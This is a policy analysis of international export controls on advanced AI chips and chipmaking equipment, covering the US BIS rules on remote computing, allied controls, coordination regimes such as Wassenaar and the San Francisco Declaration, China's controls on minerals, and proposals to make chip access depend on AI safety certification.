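BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or move them within one of those countries. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where shipments that involve only preapproved companies are exempt.

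Officials review applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. A government that tightens its controls may therefore help its companies get chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tougher licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report that names the parties, their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft could therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or French competitor there would need one. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, but it also leaves more of the region's computing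 power with companies that the US government can easily regulate.

#### Rented computing

The rule's other main part applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 5,070 H20s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which together have almost three times that much TPP. The limit is low enough to affect serious training but leaves room for many ordinary business uses.

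A company can't avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing work. Holland & Knight report that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.

Exporters must ask data centres how they check their customers, including how they establish who owns or controls those customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. The controls still apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s for a local bank, and the bank leaves a year later. If the operator then wants to rent all the chips to a Chinese AI developer, the operator itself needs a licence, even though the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get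 a licence if they want to continue.

The rule exempts computing that runs only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show, if someone files a report with BIS. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because an official who sees that a Chinese company is renting 5,000 chips can't tell from the contract alone whether the company is using them to rank videos or to train a language model.

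#### The dispute over what was already illegal

BIS also claims that some of these rentals broke the law all along. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now argues that this phrase covers any Chinese company that indirectly bought the chips or rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks this as a ban that supposedly existed for years without anyone noticing. Companies have grounds to complain, because BIS had told them that its rules did not cover computing services.

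The legal basis for the new limit is also uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers over rented computing. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to a controlled chip, and that it has always attached conditions to how buyers use one. That argument is stronger for new shipments of chips than for chips that a foreign company already owns and rents out.

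#### Chip designers and factories

A factory may not know whether the chip it is making for a customer is an AI chip. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore presumed that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of showing that a chip isn't controlled when the designer or its parent is in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or certain other countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, also in November.

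BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of the machines that make chips. These controls take longer to have an effect than controls on the chips themselves, because a country that can't buy new machines can keep using those it has. But controls on machines limit how many advanced chips China can make for itself, which restrictions on Nvidia's sales cannot do.

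The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China since 2019 by not granting a licence. On 1 September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory repeats the printing steps. The Dutch rules name no target country and apply to all exports outside the EU. In April 2025 the government extended them to more measuring and inspection equipment.

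The United States and the Netherlands have both controlled exports of ASML's 1970i and 1980i chipmaking machines. The United States had required licences for some shipments to China, although ASML builds the machines in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. When BIS extended its controls on foreign chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries.

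Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. They include lithography machines and machines for cleaning silicon wafers, depositing thin layers on them and etching patterns into them. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry decides on licences. Like the Netherlands, Japan did not name China, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for about forty friendly countries and regions. Japan's list covered more stages of chipmaking than the first Dutch one, because Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Screen make many different machines.

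### The EU and Britain

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The European Commission updates the list of controlled goods, Annex I, which applies in all 27 member states. National authorities decide on export licences, so a German company applies to the German export office. Most listed goods, including chips, can move between member states without a licence.

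The European Commission mostly copied items that international control groups had agreed on. In September 2025 it also added items that those groups had not formally agreed on, including some chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and some advanced computing chips. The entries took effect that November. Their thresholds may differ from the American ones, so a European exporter has to check a chip against both lists.

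Member states have two other important powers:

- Under Article 9, a state can control items that are not on the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch used this article for ASML's machines. Other member states can apply the Dutch list to their own exporters, but they don't have to.
- Under Article 4, national authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if they believe it may serve a weapons programme or certain military uses.

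A foreign government can negotiate with the Commission over adding an item to the EU's common control list, but it has to ask the government of the member state concerned whether a particular machine will be shipped.

Britain kept a similar system when it left the EU, but it now decides on changes to its control list alone. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers change the list, and the Department for Business and Trade decides on licences after advice from other departments. In April 2024 Britain added some quantum and semiconductor technologies to the list. Since 2022 it has also been able to require a licence for unlisted goods that may have a military use in China. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's dual-use regulation, so exporters there may need to check a different list from exporters in Great Britain.

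### Where the systems differ

| System | AI-related items | Legal basis | Who decides on licences | How fast a change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment, some rented computing | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS, with other departments | Released 16 November 2026, in force 19 November |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines, in addition to the EU list | National rules under Article 9 of the EU regulation | Dutch government | Announced 6 September 2024, in force 7 September |
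| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and other listed technology | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Announced 31 March 2023, in force 23 July |
| EU | Some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment | Regulation 2021/821 | National authorities | Adopted 8 September 2025, in force 15 November |
| Britain | Some semiconductor and quantum technology, in addition to older shared lists | Export Control Act 2002 | Department for Business and Trade | Announced in March 2024, in force 1 April |

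These dates leave out the months of preparation and diplomacy before each announcement, but they still show how much faster a government can act when it doesn't have to consult first. The 2018 act lets BIS issue a binding rule without asking for public comments. Japan consulted the public before its 2023 change. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have two months to object to a new list. Speed helps prevent buyers from stockpiling, but three days' notice also gives allied governments little time to prepare a matching rule.

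Differences in what the controls cover may be harder to resolve than differences in timing. European, British and Japanese controls mainly cover goods, software or technology that leave the territory. American rules still apply to a chip after it has been exported, and now also restrict who can use it remotely. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s in a Frankfurt data centre, the German operator generally needs no German licence, because no chip leaves the country, but under the November rule it needs permission from the US government.

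## Can states coordinate their chip controls?

States have coordinated their controls on chipmaking machines, but they have no joint agreement on AI chips. In 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each restricted exports of machines that Chinese factories needed from them. To control the chips themselves, the United States still relies mainly on applying its own law abroad. It and nine partners promised closer cooperation in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, but the declaration does not require any of them to refuse a sale.

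### Why one missing supplier matters

Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year, 40 each from countries A and B and 20 from country C. Manufacturers in each country can raise their output for China by half.

| Who refuses to sell | A sells | B sells | C sells | China receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| A | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
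| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A acts alone, its companies lose 40 sales and China loses only ten machines. C is the smallest supplier, but once A and B have stopped selling, C alone decides whether China gets 30 machines or none. C also has a strong reason to stay out of the agreement, since its sales have risen by half and it can probably charge more. Later it could build new factories and replace more of what A and B used to sell.

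Substitutes weaken an export control less when they are worse or hard to make. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China without help from another supplier. For AI chips, the main alternative seller, Huawei, is in China. Orders that Nvidia can't fill may go to Huawei, and no agreement among other states can prevent that.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the Australia Group

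During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris from 1950. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. If a French company wanted to sell a tightly controlled computer to Moscow, the French government had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could veto it.

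CoCom's veto stopped one member's companies from taking an order that another member had refused. It also gave the United States a say over its allies' trade. The allies resented this, especially because the United States often asked for exceptions itself. CoCom had no founding treaty and could not punish anyone. In 1957 Britain stopped applying a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union, and most other members soon did the same.

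Enforcement was also up to each government. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines and control equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sales became public, Japan and Norway tightened their laws, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its members no longer agreed on a common enemy.

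The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War export control body, in 1996. Its 42 members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself which exports to license. Members tell each other about certain refusals. If a member approves a sale of a sensitive item that another has refused in the past three years, it must report the approval but doesn't need permission. Members change the lists only by consensus, so Russia, a founding member, can block a new entry on chips. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia all matter to the chip trade but are not members.

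Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar members have struggled to update the lists. Several have adopted nearly identical national controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for Russia to agree.

The Australia Group covers goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Australia set it up in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Under its no-undercut rule, if one member has refused an export request, another member must consult it before approving an essentially identical one. The rule is weaker than CoCom's veto, because the second government can still approve the sale. But that government at least learns why the first refused, and a buyer can't count on it being unaware of the refusal.

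| Arrangement | Common list | What happens after one member refuses a sale |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes | For tightly controlled items, one objection blocks the sale |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Others may sell, but must report it for sensitive items |
| Australia Group | Yes | Others must consult the first member before they sell |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | Nothing specified |

The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, is probably the best model for chip controls. Its members share an aim that most governments support, since few want to defend the sale of nerve-gas ingredients. Chip controls lack such a widely supported aim because the same chip can train a weapons model or a shopping assistant, and governments disagree about how much of a threat China is.

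### How three governments aligned in 2023

In October 2022 the United States barred American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from supplying China's most advanced chip factories without a licence. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell many of their machines to those factories. The United States was in the position of country A, with its companies losing orders that foreign rivals might take.

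Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chip export controls in Washington in January 2023. Japan and the Netherlands then acted through their own national rules, so the three governments did not need a treaty. Because they published no text, outsiders could not check what each government had promised.

Almost eleven months also passed between the first American rule and the Dutch one, which gave Chinese factories time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders it had been unable to fill, so stockpiling explains only part of it.

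The United States then rewarded countries that aligned their controls with its own. In September 2024 it introduced an exception that lets exporters send certain newly controlled goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. The exemption for foreign-made equipment that December went further, because it meant ASML and Tokyo Electron did not need the new American licences. This was a valuable reward for aligning, since South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore did not get the exemption.

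Congress may now give allies a deadline instead of a reward. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require the US government to seek comparable controls from its allies first. According to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), the Senate version allows 150 days for this, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy fails and more delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign chipmaking machines itself. The bill would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other services at listed Chinese factories, and officials would normally refuse to grant these licences.

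The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Congress was adding it to the annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Congress rarely fails to pass the defence bill, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

### What the San Francisco Declaration says

Pax Silica covers much more of the supply chain than the 2023 understanding did. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. According to VOA, the State Department said Pax Silica aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure.

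Membership of Pax Silica then grew quickly. The Dutch foreign trade minister and the European Commission signed on the same day in June 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Germany and Greece also joined, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). By that summer, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and ask why Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean still considers it better placed than other small-group arrangements.

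The United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which is barely two pages long. Most of it is a preamble about resilient supply chains, fair competition and economic coercion. The signatories then describe two things they agree to protect.

The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains. An item counts if its "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' economic or national security.

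The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy, communications and the digital systems that run them. The concern is disruption, hostile control or exposure of data. A container terminal that handles AI servers could therefore qualify, along with the factory that made their chips.

The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and repeat an earlier commitment to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. That commitment is the closest the text comes to export controls, a term it never uses. The text does not require governments to adopt any safeguard, and it contains no chip list, licensing rule, deadline or penalty. Business Today was therefore generous in writing that the declaration commits the signatories to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer.

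The declaration therefore had no immediate effect at customs. Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟* also concluded that it imposes no new direct restrictions on China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* cites a source who said the declaration does not single out China. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

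The details depend on working groups. The State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The third and fifth groups seem the natural places to discuss chip smuggling, though neither has a published mandate to write common controls. Business Today reports that the signatories also expect to share information on where their supply chains need more suppliers. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. Whether any group produces a list by mid-May 2027 would be a useful early sign.

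#### Have the Europeans signed?

Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission do not appear to have signed by early December. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said around the time of the ceremony that the three countries would sign within days. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that he also expected the Commission to sign. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories on 3 December. That article is a weak source, and a later signature may have received little attention.

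On 30 November, Germany and Sweden joined France, Belgium and Portugal in backing Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Europeans may have waited because a declaration about shared vigilance would have been awkward to sign that week. This is only a guess, and it is weakened by the fact that the Dutch joined Pax Silica in June while their minister was in Washington to lobby against the same bill.

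### What a stronger agreement would add

Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders a machine from a Dutch manufacturer. Dutch officials refuse a licence because they suspect the real buyer is a blacklisted Chinese chip factory. The trading company then tries a Japanese manufacturer. Four additions to the present arrangements would make it harder for the second order to succeed.

Under a common list, the Dutch and Japanese rules would cover the same machine, using the same measurements and the same presumption about when to refuse an export licence. The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technology by the harm that could follow from its loss, which a customs officer can't measure. A list for AI chips could start with the processing thresholds the United States already uses, though US partners would want a say in setting them.

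The members would also need a way to update the control list. If changes required consensus, one member could block them, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Majority voting would be faster, but the Dutch government is unlikely to let other governments decide what ASML may sell. As a compromise, a new entry could take effect after 30 days for every member that hadn't objected. The entry wouldn't bind members that objected, and everyone would know which members those were.

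Under a **no-undercut rule**, Tokyo would have to consult The Hague before approving the order. The rule needs a time limit for answers, perhaps twenty days, because otherwise one government could delay another's exports by not replying. It should also apply when the same end user orders under a different name. A full veto would prevent undercutting more reliably, but few governments would accept one for a trade this valuable.

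**Shared refusals and end-user data.** The no-undercut rule works only if Japanese officials know about the Dutch refusal and who the Dutch thought the real buyer was. The November 2026 American rule requires exporters to report many chip shipments to Washington, while Malaysia's trade minister says his government doesn't know who imports the chips. Sharing information could help both governments, since Malaysia can visit the data centres and Washington can compare sales. Chip registries and location checks could supply more data later.

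Companies would have reason to worry about governments sharing data on their orders. ASML's order book, for example, would interest officials in countries with rival makers of chipmaking tools. Members of an agreement could restrict the data to licensing and customs staff, forbid its use in trade talks and suspend access after a leak.

A single shipment of servers may leave records in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and police in each country see only some of them. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers that may have contained Nvidia chips would end up. It brought the charges under its own fraud law rather than American export law. An agreement could let investigators use each other's evidence in such cases and require members to make false end-user statements a crime.

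Partners will also want something in return. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that Washington should commit money as well as make requests. It suggests, for example, that the US Defense Department promise to buy gallium from a new plant for twenty years. For chip controls, the most attractive offer might be easier access to American chips, which would cost Washington less and give it a reason to check how the partner enforces the rules.

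### How well have the controls worked?

The controls appear to have slowed China's production of advanced chips more than its ability to obtain foreign ones. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will be a small fraction of Nvidia's. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to repeat printing steps on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. SMIC still made an advanced phone processor for Huawei in 2023, which surprised many people who had expected the controls to hold it further back.

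Nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without controls. China was behind before 2022, and the controls gave its companies a stronger reason to buy at home. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that tighter limits would speed up China's work on competing machines. ASML earns a lot from selling to China, but the argument is reasonable, since a Chinese toolmaker can find customers more easily if its foreign rivals can't serve them.

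Controls on machines are also less effective when buyers have had time to prepare. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to the same article. A joint limit on servicing could therefore have an effect sooner than a ban on new sales. It would also be riskier, because Chinese factories supply ordinary chips to the rest of the world. Gore-Langton warns that a halt to maintenance could stall a large part of global production.

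Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China are large and uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, which measures the total stock rather than one year's smuggling. Both estimates rely on indirect evidence because smugglers hide their sales.

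These estimates show that enforcement has been poor, but that doesn't mean the controls were useless. A smuggled chip usually costs more, comes without the manufacturer's support and may arrive late. A developer also can't plan a very large data centre around deliveries that could stop at short notice. But smuggled chips are still used to train models, so counting only official exports makes the controls look much more effective than they are.

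The US government is divided on enforcement. According to Business Today, President Trump ordered a crackdown in November on companies suspected of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China, the third such action he had authorised that year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, reportedly opposed it. Partner states may consider this division when deciding how many inspectors to hire.

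American and European officials disagree about whether chipmaking machines are leaking to China. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insists there is "no leakage" from Europe (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). In June the United States accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and Gore-Langton notes that nobody has made evidence public. Shared end-user data and a joint inspection could have settled the question.

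#### The cost in sales

Companies in the states that impose chip controls lose money. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after Washington required licences for its H20 chip in April 2025. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang. IO+ puts the 2025 share at 33%, perhaps because it excludes servicing and counts only machines. The fall is due partly to controls and partly to the end of an earlier buying rush.

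A full ban on servicing would cost ASML more. Dassen estimated that it could cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, ASML would lose €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion in revenue a year. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply important parts of ASML's machines, would lose business too. Coordination spreads such losses more evenly among rivals but doesn't remove them. The lost money might otherwise have paid for research into the next generation of machines.

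### China's controls on minerals

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

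It tightened its controls in stages:

- In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It later added some graphite products and antimony, as Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026) recounts.
- In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider American chip controls.
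- In April 2025 it restricted certain rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. This followed new American tariffs.
- In October 2025 it widened the rare-earth controls dramatically, shortly after the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

The pressure worked, at least for a while. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, China suspended the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 rules, and the United States suspended its extended blacklist for a year. China's earlier ban on sending dual-use goods to American military users stayed in force.

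The truce has lasted only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, China extended its pause on the October 2025 rules until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause on the mineral ban runs until 27 January. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology at their November summit in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry has said that the new American chip rule broke understandings between the two leaders, and has threatened countermeasures.

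Smaller allies may be easier targets for retaliation. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a company at the centre of a dispute with the Dutch government, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* notes that it was unclear whether Japan would get the same relief on rare earths as the United States. If Washington negotiates a truce only for itself, a partner that helped enforce US controls could still face retaliation.

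A coordinated group could prepare for this by sharing stocks of gallium, agreeing to respond jointly to pressure on any member, and paying for refineries outside China. The San Francisco signatories mention economic coercion, but they have made no such promises to each other. New mines and refineries also take years to build, so for now China can do damage faster than its customers can find another supplier.

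### Why allies hesitate

Coordination would benefit the United States by stopping foreign companies from replacing American suppliers and by bringing in police and customs officers who can act where Americans can't. Partner states would also benefit, because they could shape the rules instead of receiving them from Washington, and their companies would face one predictable list of controlled goods.

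The Dutch government accepts controls but objects to having another country write them. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government prefers to decide case by case and told POLITICO that the MATCH Act's reach was unacceptable between partners. At the November trade meeting, Šefčovič said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Supporters of the bill can answer that years of agreement have left gaps, and that a deadline may be the only way to close them. The threat might bring a quicker deal on chipmaking machines, but a government that joins under threat has little reason to enforce the rules well.

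Europe and the United States also disagree about which country is the main threat. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, which argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China, and that Europeans doubt Washington's position on Moscow. CoCom's members often disagreed, but they shared a main opponent.

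The allies' strongest complaint is that the United States changes its policy without involving them. Washington pressed the Dutch to restrict older ASML machines, then allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis said, "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense." One possible defence is that a machine can make chips for many years, while a sold chip soon becomes outdated. But the H200 can train advanced models today, and a Dutch voter could fairly ask why ASML's workers should bear the cost of export controls when Nvidia's need not.

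The new declaration does little to protect its signatories from such changes. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it on 15 November, and the next day the United States released a rule that requires licences for many chip shipments to both. The rule also made some South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspend shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News. South Korea had also signed the declaration, which gave none of the three countries a right to be consulted first.

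American controls have become part of trade bargaining too. Before the Shenzhen summit, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the talks would probably centre on exchanging Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. If Washington can trade a control for minerals, its allies have reason to doubt that the control was ever about security. A Japanese minister who had told companies to give up Chinese sales for national security would struggle to defend that instruction if the United States traded the same concession to Beijing a year later.

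An agreement could reduce this problem if the duty to consult also applied to the United States. It would give partners confidential notice, say 45 days, before tightening or loosening a shared control, and would discuss with them any trade deal that affected the common list. American officials would object that notice invites leaks and stockpiling, so the agreement could let them tighten a control without notice in an emergency. Loosening would still require notice, because it is rarely urgent and leaves allies more exposed than tightening does.

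## Should access to chips depend on safety checks?

Governments could enforce AI safety standards by allowing exports of advanced chips only to states that meet them. This would work only if refused buyers had no good alternative and complying buyers could count on getting chips. No government has tried it. The United States decides who gets chips mainly by looking at a country's ties to Washington and the risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. It does not consider whether the country tests its AI models.

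Making access to chips depend on safety checks appeals to people who see gaps in both audit agreements and chip controls. An audit agreement sets standards but usually has no penalty for ignoring them. Chip controls are a penalty, but the states that apply them disagree about what they are for.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its assessors would check whether a country has written the agreed standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them. The national regulator would still deal with the companies, so an American developer would not have to show its training methods to international staff, who might leak them.

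In one version of the plan, each country would license the training and release of large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggested that a "large" model could be, for example, one trained with more than 10^24 operations, though California's threshold is now a hundred times higher.

Members would admit an AI product only if every country in its supply chain was certified, and they could refuse to send chips to uncertified countries. A member might also have to write these restrictions into its law to keep its own certificate. Under this arrangement, governments would need political will to stop punishing a rule-breaker, whereas they normally need it to start. However, if one very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could collapse.

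The import rule looks much harder to apply than the chip rule. A customs officer can check a server's serial number, but can't tell whether the engineer who designed a car's brakes used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would need better ways to control software.

### How a bad report hurts in aviation, shipping and banking

The proposal copies three existing systems. In each, an international body assesses countries, and other people make a bad assessment expensive.

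The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the American regulator, the FAA, runs its own checks against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American flights but could not add new ones until September 2023. China and the EU have related rules.

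The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way. If a state falls short, other countries may detain its ships in port or turn them away. Ships that have called at that state's ports may also face inspections and delays elsewhere. Shipowners then lose money, which gives them a reason to complain to their government.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, examines a country's laws and whether they achieve eleven practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere check transfers to and from listed countries more closely, so an ordinary importer there may face slower and more expensive payments. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether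 money laundering fell.

These systems show that an international body can have influence without the power to punish. But a similar system for AI may be harder to make work than these examples suggest. An airline that wants to serve New York has to land there, while a country without access to Nvidia chips may be able to buy Chinese ones or rent computing power abroad. Assessments can also overrate a regulator. The FAA was among the most respected aviation regulators in the world when it approved the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

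### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and large amounts of cloud computing from outsiders who might undermine the rules. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous abilities. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so each member would apply the common standards through its own law. Members that didn't could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

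In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI. If it found that a country didn't meet its safeguards, members of the agreement would stop selling that country large quantities of the most advanced chips, and could resume sales once it complied. He is particularly worried about "compute havens", countries that might attract AI developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money.

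His agreement would start by tracking chips. Chipmakers would give each advanced chip an identity number and report its sales to a registry. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check samples of chips in person, and manufacturers would later add security features to the chips. Members would withhold chips over safety only at the last stage.

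| | Jurisdictional certification | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An international body assesses each country's laws and regulator | A central body's experts and other members, with powerful states also using their own intelligence and diplomacy | An international AI agency |
| What members withhold | AI chips and other inputs, and access to their markets for AI products | Chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | Large quantities of the most advanced chips, and the equipment to make them |
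| What members share | Monitoring staff, help for regulators, safe AI technology | Cheaper access to models, computing capacity, training, cash | Mainly access to chips, with research and other benefits through the agency |

O'Keefe focuses most on what poorer members would receive, while Belfield focuses most on how members would know where the chips are. Trager and colleagues propose the strongest penalty, because a country could lose customers as well as supplies.

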